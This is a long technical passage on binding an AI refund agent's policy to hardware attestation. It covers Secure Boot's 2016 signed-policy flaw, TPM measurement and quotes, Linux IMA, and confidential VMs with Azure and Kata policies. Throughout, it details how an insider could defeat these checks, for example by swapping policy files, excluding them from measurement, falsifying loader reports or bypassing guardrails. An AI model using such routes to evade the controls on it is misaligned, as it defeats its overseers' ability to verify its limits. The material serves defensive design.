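In 2016 two researchers using the names my123 and slipstream found policy files with genuine Microsoft signatures and showed that the files could switch off a security check on machines Microsoft had never intended them for. No private key had leaked, although news coverage such as Redmondmag's *Windows PC Secure Boot Compromise* (2016) described a leaked "golden key", the phrase the researchers used.

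Secure Boot blocks start-up software that lacks an approved signature. On some devices, such as Windows phones, the owner cannot turn it off. Microsoft's engineers sometimes needed to relax it for development or repair, so the company created signed policy files that the boot manager, the program that starts Windows, reads very early. According to slipstream's *Secure Golden Key Boot*, some of these policies allow test signing, which lets a machine run code that its developer has signed without Microsoft's approval. Microsoft meant to tie every such policy to one device by including a device identifier in it. The boot manager would reject the policy if the identifier did not match the machine.

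While developing a new version of Windows 10, Microsoft added "supplemental" policies. A supplemental policy was a fragment that the new boot manager was supposed to merge into a full base policy only if the conditions listed in the fragment were met. The fragment contained no device identifier and no rules against test signing.

Older boot managers had no code for merging, so they skipped the conditions and treated the fragment as a complete policy. The fragment had a valid signature and no identifier that could fail to match. Since a valid policy was in place, the boot manager did not fall back on its built-in default, which would have blocked test signing. An attacker could then allow test signing for the boot manager itself and start the machine with code the attacker had signed.

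Microsoft (2016) confirmed that an attacker with administrator rights or physical access could use the flaw to disable code integrity checks. It recorded no exploitation at the time. The access requirement is less reassuring for the refund agent because the shop's insider has administrator rights.

According to slipstream, Microsoft first declined to fix the problem, then changed its mind and paid a bounty. Its July update blacklisted most of the policies, but older boot managers did not check the blacklist before loading a policy, and an attacker could install an older boot manager still signed by Microsoft. A second update in August, Microsoft's *MS16-100* (2016), dealt with affected boot managers. When slipstream compared several boot managers with the new list of revoked hashes, none matched, though slipstream acknowledged that the check may have used the wrong hash. According to slipstream,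 Microsoft could never revoke every old boot manager, because that would break installation discs, recovery partitions and backups.

The shop could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose it signs a holiday supplement that raises the limit for a few loyal customers, expecting the engine to merge it with the main policy. If an older engine loads only the supplement, the ordinary 200-euro limit may disappear. A simpler case of the same problem occurs if the refund agent's server loads the wholesale policy.

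A signature therefore has to cover the policy's scope, meaning which system it is for and which other files it needs. The manifest gives these in its "system" entry and its complete file list. But the Secure Boot policies also contained conditions, and older software skipped them. So the loader must reject a manifest that has no scope, and also one with a field it does not recognise, because that field may be a restriction. Fiset and colleagues instead recommend that a verifier of their HSM evidence normally skip unknown fields. That is reasonable for a description of a device, where an extra detail rarely changes the meaning of the rest, but skipping unknown fields in a policy would recreate the 2016 flaw.

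### Would a key in software do?

A signature from a key in an ordinary file is mathematically the same as one from an HSM, so the loader cannot tell them apart. Adobe's HSMs also did not stop the malware, so the shop might reasonably ask whether an HSM is worth its price.

An HSM would mainly protect the shop against copying of its signing key. An attacker who copies a key file can sign policies on another computer for as long as the shop's servers accept that key, and the shop may never learn that the copy exists. With an HSM, the attacker needs access to the device for every signature. Adobe could therefore stop the attackers from signing by shutting down its signing system. It did so immediately after verifying the signatures, according to the company statement reproduced in *Speaking of Code Signing* (Walton, 2012).

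An HSM can also log each use of a key, which helps establish when misuse began. Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012) dates the malicious signatures to July 25 and 26. Adobe revoked its certificate only for code signed after July 10, so older signatures remained valid. But logging helps only if somebody compares the log with the list of approved changes. Adobe disclosed the misuse two months after the signatures, after the malicious programs were discovered.

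The shop could also have a quorum without a shared HSM. Each approver would sign the manifest with a personal key, and the loader would require valid signatures from two of five named people. This ties every approval to the exact manifest, which a quorum on a shared key may not do, and no HSM administrator can lower the number of signatures required. The personal keys still need protection against copying, which a smartcard or USB token can provide. Fiset and colleagues count both as HSMs. This is probably the better choice for a shop with one agent and a limit that rarely changes. A larger, shared HSM makes more sense for a company that signs policies for many systems, or that also wants the device to release payment credentials only to servers that have passed a check.

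## Measuring the loaded policy and signing the measurement with a TPM

The loader that checks the refund agent's manifest runs on a server the insider administers, so the loader's report proves little. A TPM's signed record is better evidence, provided it covers everything that affects the agent's decisions and the policy engine uses the same bytes the server measured.

### How a register accumulates measurements

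A TPM stores measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Under the rules in Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), a PCR returns to its starting value when the machine restarts. Otherwise, with a few exceptions, software can change it only by extending it:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || digest)

Here `digest` is the hash of the newly measured item, `||` joins two byte strings end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The TPM hashes the old value with the new digest and stores the result. One 32-byte register can therefore reflect thousands of measurements, and no command lets a caller set it to a chosen value.

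A toy version with small numbers shows the effect. Replace H with h(x, y) = (31x + 17y + 7) mod 256, where x is the old value, y is the new digest, and "mod 256" means the remainder after division by 256. The register starts at 0. Suppose the policy engine has the digest 40, the refund policy 90 and the gateway settings 12. The first step gives 17 × 40 + 7 = 687, which leaves a remainder of 175. The other steps work the same way:

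| What the server measures, in order | After the first | After the second | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine 40, policy 90, settings 12 | 175 | 50 | 225 |
| Engine 40, altered policy 91, settings 12 | 175 | 67 | 240 |
| Engine 40, settings 12, policy 90 | 175 | 4 | 125 |

Changing the policy's digest by one changes the final value from 225 to 240. Measuring the same three items in a different order gives 125, so the loader must measure them in a fixed order, or a server that loaded the correct items will fail the comparison.

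The toy function is not secure, because an insider who loads the altered policy can solve a short equation to find that settings with the digest 237 bring the register back to 225. SHA-256 has no known shortcut of this kind.

### From power-on to the policy file

By the time the loader opens the refund policy, the server has already run a good deal of other software, and any of it could interfere. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and extends a PCR with the result before handing over control. UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists which register each stage uses on Linux. These are the ones that matter most to the shop:

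| Who measures | What it measures | PCR |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Its own code | 0 |
| Firmware | The boot loader | 4 |
| Firmware | Whether Secure Boot is on, and its certificates | 7 |
| systemd-stub, a small program that starts the kernel | The kernel and the files packaged with it | 11 |
| systemd-stub | Kernel options and extra configuration | 12 |
| Linux kernel | Selected files, as programs open them | 10 |

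The chain starts with the first instructions the processor runs after a reset. No earlier code can measure them, so they belong to the root of trust. The Trusted Computing Group defines roots of trust as elements that "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable".

If the insider installs a modified boot loader, the firmware records its hash before running it, and the boot loader cannot remove that hash afterwards. The boot loader still runs, because measurement alone, unlike Secure Boot, doesn't block anything. But measurement can reveal things that Secure Boot lets through. Wisehart gives the example of a malicious driver with a valid signature, whose unfamiliar hash would still appear in the record.

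A PCR's final value does not identify which item changed. The values also change for legitimate reasons, such as a firmware update, which alters PCR 0, or a memory replacement, which alters PCR 1. The server therefore keeps an event log, a list of every measurement with a short description. The log can be stored in an ordinary, unprotected file. A verifier replays it by applying the extend rule to each entry in turn, then compares the result with the register. In the toy example, an insider who loads policy 91 could edit the log to show 40, 90 and 12. The replay would give 225, but the register would hold 240.

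The log's descriptions are less trustworthy than its hashes. For example, when systemd, which manages start-up on most Linux systems, measures its boot menu's configuration file, the log entry includes the file's name, but the hash covers only its contents. An insider could change such a name in the log without affecting the replay, so the verifier should identify files by their hashes.

### Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture

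Firmware and boot loaders finish before the refund agent starts. The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can then continue the record. It hashes a file before a program uses it, adds the hash to a list and extends PCR 10. According to the Linux-IMA project, no software attack can alter the list undetected if it is anchored in a TPM.

IMA measures only the files that its rules select. Each rule in the Linux kernel's format has an action, such as `measure` or `dont_measure`, followed by conditions. These can refer to security labels, so the shop could label the agent's policy files and have IMA measure everything with that label. But the insider is an administrator and can load rules too. One `dont_measure` rule for the policy folder would keep an altered limit off the measurement list, so the server also has to measure IMA's rules.

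Some settings are not stored in files. If the gateway takes its log-only switch from an environment variable, a setting passed to a program when it starts, IMA can list the right hash for every file while the gateway blocks nothing. The simplest remedy is to make the gateway read that switch from a measured file and ignore the variable.

Two identical servers will usually have different values in PCR 10, because their programs open files in slightly different orders. The verifier therefore has to replay IMA's list and check each entry, since it can't compare the register with a single approved value.

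### When the engine reads different bytes

Suppose the loader hashes the refund policy and then gives the engine the file's name. The engine opens the file again a few milliseconds later. If the insider's script swaps in the 2,000-euro version between those two steps, the engine loads that version, but the record shows the approved hash.

IMA can detect some versions of this trick. According to a comment in the Linux kernel's source code, opening a measured file for writing while another program is reading it results in a "time of measure, time of use" error, and if a program starts reading a file that is already open for writing, the measurement itself may be wrong. In either case the kernel adds a violation to the list. A verifier should treat a violation on a policy file as a failure, because it can't determine which bytes the engine received.

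Leaving no gap is better, and the shop's loader does this by passing the engine the same bytes it hashed. A read-only disk image protected by Verity, a Linux feature that checks each block of data as a program reads it, has a similar effect. systemd measures the single hash that covers the whole image before making the image available. Neither method protects the engine's memory afterwards, which is where Eclypsium attacked a running model.

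Many engines reload a policy when its file changes. IMA measures the new version when the engine opens it, so the list contains both the approved hash and the hash of the altered file. A verifier that only searched for the approved hash would find it and pass the server, so the verifier has to reject any server whose list contains a policy hash that the shop has not approved.

Even that rule misses a return to an earlier version, because by default IMA does not add an entry that is already on its list. Suppose the server starts with version 40 of the policy, which allowed refunds of up to 300 euros, and then loads version 41 with the 200-euro limit. If the insider restores version 40 without restarting the server, the list stays the same. It shows that the server has loaded both versions since it started, but not which one is in force now.

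The engine may also read rules from a second file that the loader doesn't measure. Suppose it reads `refund_policy.cedar` and then looks for an optional `refund_policy.local.cedar`, which a developer once added for testing. If the insider puts a permission for 2,000-euro refunds in the second file, a loader that hashes only the main file will still record the approved value. The evidence will be accurate but will omit the added permission. IMA would record the second file too if its rules covered the folder. A stricter design gives the engine no disk access, so it can use only the bytes the loader passes to it.

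If the server fetches its policy over the network and keeps it in memory, as it might with prompts from a database like Lilli's, IMA has no file to measure. The receiving program must then extend a PCR with the policy's hash before passing the policy to the engine. The verifier must also require that entry, because a quote produced before the fetch will be genuine and its measurements correct, but none will cover the policy.

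### A loader that reports the approved hash

Suppose the insider replaces the loader itself. The new loader hashes the approved 200-euro file, extends the PCR with the result, and then gives the engine the 2,000-euro file. In the toy example, it reports 40, 90 and 12, and the register ends at 225, the expected value. The TPM has worked correctly and will sign that value.

The TPM cannot detect a false measurement, because it only records the digests it receives. For example, systemd includes a command-line tool that lets a user measure any word into a PCR.

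The server therefore has to measure the loader before it runs. If the honest loader has the digest 60 and the kernel extends the register with it first, the four measurements 60, 40, 90 and 12 end at 254. A dishonest loader with the digest 61 can still report 40, 90 and 12, but the register ends at 77 because the loader cannot undo the measurement that the kernel made before starting it.

A modified kernel could still report a false measurement of the loader. But systemd-stub measured the kernel, the firmware measured systemd-stub, and so on back to the root of trust. A verifier that checks only the policy's hash, the last measurement in this chain, will miss changes to earlier programs, any of which the insider can use to falsify that hash.

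If the loader is written in Python or another scripting language, IMA may measure only the interpreter, which is the same on every server, and treat the script as an ordinary file that its rules do not cover. The shop's rules must therefore select the script as well.

A loader with the approved hash can also have a bug that lets an attacker take control of it while it runs. The attack would not change the hash, which is a reason to keep the loader to a few hundred lines that people can review properly.

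### A separate register for the policy

A dedicated register for the policy's measurements would have a predictable final value, like the 225 in the example, and the verifier would not need to search thousands of IMA entries for them. But a typical TPM has only 24 PCRs, and Poettering (2024), in slides for a Linux conference, explains that all the available ones already have assigned uses.

PCR 23, which the PC standard leaves for applications, is a poor choice for this measurement because software can reset it without restarting the machine. The insider could load the 2,000-euro policy, reset the register and extend it with the approved digests.

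systemd instead uses non-volatile (NV) indexes, small slots of TPM memory that software can define as needed. One type of index follows the same extend rule as a PCR. systemd calls its versions NvPCRs.

| | Ordinary PCR | Extendable NV index |
|---|---|---|
| How many | 24 on a typical TPM | As many as fit in the TPM's memory |
| How software changes it | Extend only | Extend only |
| What returns it to the start | A restart, or for PCRs 16 and 23 a software command | A restart, or deleting and re-creating the index |
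| How the TPM signs its value | In a quote | With a separate command, TPM2_NV_Certify |

The weakness of an NV index is that anyone with access to the TPM can delete it and create it again, which would give the insider the same opportunity as PCR 23. To guard against this, systemd extends PCR 9 early in the boot with each index's name, a hash of the index's public attributes, including its write rules. Those rules permit the first write only during early boot. If the insider re-creates the index later with the same rules, the TPM refuses the first write. If the insider chooses looser rules, the name no longer matches the one recorded in PCR 9.

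The verifier must then check PCR 9 along with the index, since the index's value means little without PCR 9. By default, systemd skips these later measurements unless the machine started through systemd-stub, so the verifier should treat a missing measurement as a failure.

An NV index is probably more trouble than it saves for one shop with one agent if IMA already covers the policy folder. It better suits a policy that arrives over the network, because the receiving program has to measure the policy itself anyway.

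### What a quote contains

A quote has eight fields, as the technical notes in *TPM2 Quote* list them:

| Field | What it contains | How the verifier uses it |
|---|---|---|
| `magic` | A fixed marker at the start of every statement the TPM generates | Rejects a message without it |
| `type` | The kind of statement | Rejects anything other than a quote |
| `signer` | The name of the signing key | Compares it with the key it expects |
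| `extraData` | Data from the caller, normally including the nonce | Compares it with the nonce it sent |
| `clockInfo` | The TPM's clock, with counts of resets and restarts | Detects a reboot since the last quote |
| `firmwareVersion` | The version of the TPM's own firmware | Looks for versions with known flaws |
| `pcrSelect` | Which PCRs the quote covers | Checks that no required PCR is missing |
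| `pcrDigest` | One hash over the values of those PCRs | Compares it with the values the server sent |

The quote does not contain the PCR values, because the full set might not fit in the TPM's reply when several hash functions are in use. The server reads the values separately and sends them with the quote. On a busy server, IMA may extend PCR 10 between the quote and the reading, so the values no longer match the quote. A verifier that treated every mismatch as an attack would therefore raise false alarms. The Trusted Computing Group suggests either reading the PCRs before and after the quote to confirm that they did not change, or having the server compare the values with the quote and repeat the quote until they match.

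The insider might try to get the TPM to sign a forged quote. The forgery would have the right fields, the current nonce and a `pcrDigest` calculated from the approved measurements. The attestation key, the key that signs quotes, is a restricted key, which means that it signs only hashes the TPM itself has computed. This leaves the insider with three options, none of which works:

- If the insider hashes the forgery outside the TPM and submits the hash, the TPM refuses to sign it.
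- If the insider has the TPM hash the forgery, the TPM finds the marker at the start. It then withholds the ticket that the attestation key requires before it will sign outside data.
- If the insider leaves out the marker, the TPM issues the ticket and signs, but the verifier rejects the message because the marker is missing.

The marker is the byte FF followed by the letters TCG. Under the Trusted Computing Group's rules, an attestation key can sign quotes and also general data that does not begin with the marker, as in the third option, although Wisehart writes that it can sign only quotes. The protection therefore fails if the verifier checks the signature but not the `magic` field.

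### How the verifier checks a quote

The verifier receives the quote and its signature, the PCR values, the boot event log and IMA's list. It should work through them in this order and stop at the first failure:

1. Confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM.
2. Verify the signature on the quote with that key.
3. Check the marker and the type.
4. Compare `extraData` with the nonce it sent for this request.
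5. Check that `pcrSelect` includes every PCR the shop relies on, in the right bank.
6. Recalculate `pcrDigest` from the PCR values that the server sent.
7. Replay the boot log and IMA's list, and compare the results with those PCR values.
8. Compare the log entries with the approved reference values, and confirm that the loader, the engine and every policy file are there.

The order matters because the PCR values and logs arrive unsigned. The verifier checks in step 6 that the values are the ones the TPM signed, and in step 7 that the logs agree with them. It can rely on an approved hash in the log only after both checks pass.

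Step 5 guards against an accurate quote that omits relevant PCRs. If the insider has altered the policy and IMA has recorded the change in PCR 10, the server could request a quote that covers only PCRs 0 to 7, whose values would all be correct. A "bank" in the same step is the TPM's set of PCRs for one hash function. An extend command changes only the banks for which software supplies a digest. If the server's firmware and kernel use only the SHA-256 bank, the SHA-1 registers stay at their starting values, and the insider could later extend them with a complete approved sequence.

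Keylime, an open-source system that Schear and colleagues published in 2016, automates this work for large numbers of machines. Sokolov describes it as continuously appraising signed TPM quotes against reference values. A verifier elsewhere repeatedly requests new quotes from a small program on each server. On a Linux server with IMA, Keylime also replays the file list and checks each hash against a list of approved hashes. The insider can tamper with the program on the server, but it only passes on evidence and cannot sign a false quote.

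Repeated checks detect a policy change after start-up, but with a delay. If Keylime requested a quote every ten seconds, an altered limit could govern payments for up to ten seconds before the verifier detected it, which is long enough to pay one refund of 1,900 euros.

### Sokolov's tests on an emulated TPM

Sokolov combined several of these steps for an AI agent in an experiment on one developer's workstation, using the TPM emulator swtpm 0.7.3. A simulated boot extended PCRs 0 to 3, and PCR 3 held a measurement that stood for the AI model. Sokolov also created a record of an agent's action and its outcome. He put a hash of the outcome, together with a new nonce, in the quote's `extraData` field, so that one signature covered both the machine's state and the action's outcome.

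A simple verifier checked the signature, the `extraData` field and the PCR values. It gave a different verdict in each of four cases:

| Case | What Sokolov changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Attested |
| B | The measurement for the model in PCR 3 | Contested: the signature was valid but the PCRs did not match |
| C | The nonce, while reusing the quote from case A | Expired |
| Binding | The recorded outcome, while keeping the quote from case A | Rejected |

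Binding the outcome to the quote would help the shop detect later edits to the agent's record. If the record shows a refund of 180 euros and the insider later edits it to hide a different payment, the new outcome would no longer match the hash in the quote. But a matching hash would not show that the original record was true. If the agent paid 1,900 euros and recorded 180, the TPM would sign the hash of the false record.

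Sokolov sets out other limits besides the emulated TPM and the unchecked manufacturer's certificates. The verifier did not use the standard formats for reference values and results. The action record was synthetic, and the match between these verdicts and the ones in draft internet standards was provisional. Each verdict had only one test, so the test for "Expired" covered a reused nonce but not, for example, an expired certificate.

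There was also no model file. In case B, Sokolov extended PCR 3 with a different made-up digest, and the emulator recorded it as it would a real one. The test therefore shows that a verifier can detect a changed measurement, but not that a measurement matches what an agent has loaded, which is the harder problem for the refund policy.

In an August follow-up, *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, Sokolov (2026) replaced the simple verifier with Veraison, an established open-source one, but still used an emulated TPM. This time Sokolov measured the action's outcome into PCR 4, and gave Veraison the public attestation key and the expected hash of PCRs 1 to 4. Veraison returned "affirming" for the unchanged state, and "contraindicated" both when PCR 4 held a different outcome and when Sokolov altered one byte of the signed quote.

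The follow-up also revealed a weakness that the first experiment could not have shown. Veraison's sample code for TPM quotes did not compare the nonce in `extraData` with the one it had issued, which is step 4 and a check the home-made verifier had performed. An old quote with a valid signature and matching PCRs could therefore have passed as affirming. Sokolov did not submit one to confirm this, and notes that the code was a community-maintained reference, not a production service.

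Sokolov proposes test cases for anyone building such a verifier, including a stale quote, a substituted measurement, an altered byte and a changed outcome. Each case should name the check expected to reject it. This would help the shop notice a missing nonce check if a stale quote was rejected only because someone had since updated the kernel.

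## Binding a policy to a confidential virtual machine

A TPM does not protect the copy of the refund policy in the policy engine's memory, so someone who controls the physical machine can change the refund limit there. A confidential virtual machine blocks this attack by running the operating system, the policy engine and the agent in memory that the processor encrypts.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, which is designed to protect against a hostile host. The host is the physical machine's own software, including the hypervisor that creates and runs virtual machines. A security processor on the chip generates a separate key for each virtual machine, or guest, and never gives it to the host. Host software that reads the engine's memory gets only encrypted data. If it alters that memory or restores an older copy, the hardware detects the change. The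 host can still switch the guest off, which stops refunds but does not enlarge them.

SEV-SNP keeps out the host's administrator but not the guest's, so if the shop's insider can log in to the guest as an administrator, the engine's memory is as exposed as on an ordinary server. The shop must also trust AMD and anyone with physical access to the running machine, even though, on first-generation SEV-SNP chips, researchers have extracted the secret used to derive the signing keys.

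### Where the policy's hash can go

Before the guest runs, AMD's security processor measures each page of memory that the host loads into it. In a process similar to extending a PCR, it hashes the previous digest together with the page's content hash, address, type and access permissions to produce a new digest. The final digest is the launch measurement. In a typical setup, it covers the virtual firmware, the Linux kernel and its options, a small start-up file system and the guest's initial processor state. It does not cover anything the guest later loads from a disk or the network, which would normally include the refund policy.

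The shop could put the policy in the start-up file system, so that the launch measurement covers it. But every new limit would then need a new virtual machine image. Kulke (2025), in *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes*, slides by a Microsoft engineer, points out that these images are generic while policies differ from one workload to the next. The policy's hash therefore usually goes in another field:

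| Field | Who writes it, and when | What a matching value shows |
|---|---|---|
| HOST_DATA (AMD) or MRCONFIGID (Intel) | The host, once, before the guest starts | The host declared this hash. Measured code in the guest must still compare it with the policy |
| Report data (both) | Software in the guest, for each new report | Some software in the guest chose this value |
| Runtime registers (Intel) | Software in the guest, by extending them | Software in the guest recorded these measurements and could not erase them |
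| Virtual TPM | Software in the guest, by extending PCRs | The same, provided the host cannot tamper with the virtual TPM |

HOST_DATA holds 32 bytes, enough for a SHA-256 hash, while MRCONFIGID holds 48, enough for SHA-384. A Red Hat bug report describes a policy check that failed because the instructions mixed up the two hash functions and mentioned PCRs on machines that have none. Both fields are fixed early. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the host passes Intel's configuration hashes before it creates the guest's first virtual processor.

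Report data is more flexible because the guest can supply 64 new bytes for each report. The shop's loader could hash the verifier's nonce together with the policy manifest and put the result in this field. But the value is only as reliable as the program that requested the report. If the refund agent could also request reports, a customer who took control of it could get a report containing the approved hash while the engine used another policy. AMD's report includes the requester's privilege level, which helps if the loader runs with more privilege than the agent.

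Intel's TDX also gives each guest four runtime registers. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) explains that they start at zero and are extended the same way as PCRs. A loader could extend one with the refund policy's hash. AMD's SEV-SNP has no such registers, so its guests need a virtual TPM, a program that emulates the chip. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes virtual TPMs and measured boot as recent ways to make the evidence cover software that loads at run time.

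*Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) notes that the virtual TPM typically runs outside the guest, where the host manages it. A hostile host could then falsify the measurements that the virtual TPM is supposed to protect. Newer designs move the virtual TPM into the guest's encrypted memory, at a higher privilege level than the operating system, but they require changes to the guest's software.

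### Azure's confidential containers

HOST_DATA can hold a policy's hash even though the untrusted host writes that field. Microsoft's Azure Container Instances is an example. The service runs containers, which are packages holding a program and the files it needs. Its confidential version puts each customer's group of containers in its own SEV-SNP guest. The guest agent, a program inside the guest, receives commands from software on the host specifying which containers to start.

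Encrypted memory alone would not make a confidential virtual machine safe, because the host could ask the guest agent to start a malicious container. The host could even wait until the guest had passed attestation and received its secrets before making the request. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes the architecture that Microsoft built to prevent this. The customer writes an execution policy that lists what the guest agent may do at the host's request.

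The execution policy governs the host, whereas the refund policy governs the AI agent, but hashes can connect them. If the shop used the service, the process would go like this:

1. The shop builds a container image that includes the policy engine, `refund_policy.cedar` and the gateway settings. It then generates an execution policy with tooling from Microsoft. This policy lists the hash of each layer of the image, the start command and the permitted environment variables.
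2. The shop calculates the execution policy's SHA-256 hash and gives it to the payment service as the reference value.
3. The host starts the guest, puts the hash in HOST_DATA and passes the execution policy to the guest.
4. The guest hashes the execution policy it received and compares the result with HOST_DATA.
5. The guest agent checks every later request from the host against the execution policy. The Parma paper lists 17 kinds of request, including mounting a disk, starting a container, running a command and reading logs.
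6. The payment service checks the signed report before it accepts refund requests from the guest.

Changing 200 to 2,000 in the Cedar file would change the hash of its image layer, and the guest agent would not mount that layer. Verity protects layers after they are mounted. The host cannot use an environment variable to put the gateway in log-only mode if the execution policy permits only the variable's approved value.

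A host that wants to use a different execution policy has three options:

| What the host does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Keeps the approved hash in HOST_DATA but passes the guest an altered policy | The guest finds a mismatch and refuses the policy |
| Passes an altered policy and puts its hash in HOST_DATA | The guest accepts the policy, but the signed report contains an unapproved hash |
| Replaces the guest agent with one that skips the comparison | The launch measurement changes |

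Therefore, either the guest refuses the host or the report exposes it. The shop's insider can also take the second option. The insider may have no access to Azure's hosts but can use the shop's cloud account to start a new container group with a looser policy. Azure would run the group normally, and only the payment service's check would stop it from paying refunds.

Johnson and colleagues extend this to everything the host does later. The guest starts in a measured state, with a fixed execution policy. Each request moves it to another state, and the policy allows only moves that preserve the integrity and confidentiality of the containers. By induction, no sequence of allowed requests can break either property, so a report about the starting state also supports the claim that later states preserve both.

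The induction is sound if its middle step is sound, which depends on the quality of the policy and the guest agent. The paper supports this step with careful design rather than a machine-checked proof. The argument also covers only requests from the host. If the agent fetches a new system prompt from a database, as McKinsey's Lilli did, the host makes no request, so the execution policy does not apply.

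Johnson, Volos and colleagues add in *Confidential Container Groups* (2024) that Parma "cannot protect the tenant from itself". If the shop's execution policy includes a compromised container, the guest will run it. They also stress that the protection is worthwhile only if people check the report. Microsoft's *Attestation in Confidential containers on Azure Container Instances* lists what to check besides the policy hash, including a flag for debug mode, which should be off. Customers can get either AMD's raw report or a token from Microsoft's attestation service. The raw report is the better choice for a shop that wants to rely on Microsoft as little as possible.

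Updates are less convenient because the policy stays fixed for the guest's lifetime. Raising the refund limit to 250 euros means building a new image, generating a new execution policy, distributing its hash and starting a new guest. That is tolerable twice a year, and unlike Linux's measurement list, a fixed policy leaves no doubt about which version is in force.

The policy file should stay in the read-only image. Parma encrypts and checks writable storage, but the host can replace a data block with an older version without being detected. A running total of each customer's refunds kept in writable storage could be rolled back this way.

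Johnson and colleagues measured the cost on a server with a 32-core AMD processor:

| Test | Slowdown from SEV-SNP | Further slowdown from the execution policy |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC2017, a set of processor tests | 13% | Under 1% |
| redis, an in-memory database | 18% | 1% |
| Triton, NVIDIA's server for AI models | 26% | 1% |

Individual SPEC tests slowed by 1 to 38 percent under SEV-SNP, and the largest slowdown was in a test that used the disk heavily. The execution policy adds little overhead because the guest agent checks it only when the host makes a request.

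### Kata Containers and permissive policies

Kata Containers is open-source software that runs containers inside virtual machines, and the Confidential Containers project uses it with TEEs from several manufacturers. Kata usually works with Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Kubernetes can add or change settings before a container starts, so the guest cannot simply require the settings to match the customer's original file.

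Kulke compares three responses. Restricting Kubernetes itself would require a lot of extra software, because its interface is huge and still growing. Logging every request for a verifier to replay would resemble Linux's file measurements, but some requests are unpredictable and not every TEE has registers for the log. Kata instead puts a policy in the guest that rejects requests by default and permits the ones the workload needs. A tool generates this policy from the Kubernetes configuration. Microsoft's *Security policy for Confidential Containers on Azure Kubernetes Service* gives the error for a forbidden request as "blocked by policy".

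The policy reaches the guest in a document called initdata, which pairs file names with file contents. According to Edgeless Systems, in its product Contrast the document's hash goes in HOST_DATA on AMD and in MRCONFIGID on Intel. Initdata could also carry the shop's refund manifest if the shop wrote a loader to read it from there. The shop could then change the limit without rebuilding the container image, though it would still have to start a new guest.

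A valid hash offers no protection if the policy it covers permits everything. Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Deploying confidential containers on Azure* warns customers not to use the default permissive Kata policy in production. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* says they must at least disable the request that runs a new command inside a container, because a cluster administrator could use it to read sensitive data. The shop's insider could use the same request to restart the gateway in log-only mode, and every hash in the report would still be correct, including the hash of the permissive policy.

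Even a restrictive policy can leave gaps. Documentation for an earlier version of Contrast, from Edgeless Systems, lists several:

- The host could start containers in any order or leave some out. If the shop ran its guardrail in a separate container and the agent worked without it, the host could omit the guardrail.
- Environment variables could be missing. This would matter if the gateway enforced its policy only when a variable told it to.
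- The guest did not check the integrity of storage outside the container's main file system. That includes ConfigMaps, the usual place for settings in Kubernetes, so a refund policy kept in one would have had no protection.

Kulke attributes the ordering problem to the fact that the policy keeps no record of earlier requests, so it cannot require one container to start before another. Parma's policies can store this information, and when Kulke gave the talk, Kata's developers were working on a similar feature. Kulke also warns that changes to Kata's own interface can give attackers new ways in, so someone has to keep reviewing the policy as the software changes.

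### Proof that a guardrail ran

Azure's containers are designed for customers who distrust the host. Jin and colleagues, whose guardrail test is mentioned earlier, consider instead a developer who may advertise an agent with a safety guardrail and then not run the guardrail. Users cannot inspect the agent because its prompts and code are private.

In one design, a public wrapper program contains the guardrail, and the trusted execution environment (TEE) measures the wrapper as it starts. The developer's private agent enters the TEE afterwards and is not measured. The agent can reach a language model only through the wrapper's proxy, which applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs. When the agent produces a response, the wrapper can request a report that contains hashes of the user's message and the response. The user compares the measurement with the public code and checks both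 hashes.

A version for the messaging service Telegram left the user's message out of the hash. Its report could therefore show that a guarded agent wrote an answer, but not which question the agent was answering. This could matter a good deal for an answer such as "Yes, you should invest", whose meaning depends on the question.

In Jin and colleagues' tests, guardrail checks and responses took 25 to 38 percent longer with the TEE than without it. Producing a report added about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server with the TEE cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for the server without it. That ratio exaggerates the price of attestation for a company that already uses larger servers, because the server without the TEE was very small, while the other had enough memory to hold the entire guardrail system.

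A dishonest developer can get around the guardrail even when it runs exactly as promised. Users can verify the guardrail only if its code is public, so the developer can test wordings on a copy until one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a valid proof. The guardrail also makes mistakes without any attacker. The content filter missed some unsafe material, and 41 percent of its flags were wrong.

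The refund limit is much harder to evade, because a 1,900-euro refund exceeds a 200-euro limit even if the requester knows the rule. Attesting a numerical rule is therefore more informative than attesting a classifier.

Two parts of the experiment also lay outside the TEE's protection. The content filter's model ran on an outside service, so the measurement covered the code that called the model but not the model itself. Amazon's hypervisor performed the measurement, so users had to trust Amazon in a way that SEV-SNP is designed to avoid.

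The unmeasured agent may also be able to bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the TEE. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only prompts, which cannot run as programs. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, instead use SEV-SNP's privilege levels. Their system, Omega, runs agents with less privilege than the software that checks their tool calls, so an agent cannot alter the checker's memory. This design would suit a refund agent that writes and runs its own code.

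### Settings that arrive after launch

Many settings reach a guest only after the hardware has measured it. Start-up tools install login keys and configure the firewall, and Kubernetes can change network rules while a program is running. Galanou and colleagues describe how a workload could start with strict network isolation and lose it later if someone compromises the controller. The launch measurement would not change. For the shop, such a change in network rules could let the agent bypass the gateway and reach the payment system directly.

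Their remedy is to put the measuring software inside the guest and have the hardware measure that software at launch. It has four main parts:

- A pre-verifier runs during start-up. It checks the main file system and the initial configuration against hashes in the kernel's options, which the launch measurement covers.
- A policy enforcer applies later settings from authorised people and blocks other programs from protected files.
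- A recorder logs those changes and hashes the files that a verifier asks about.
- A reporter collects the evidence, adds the verifier's nonce and signs the result. It also puts the evidence's hash in the report data of a new hardware report.

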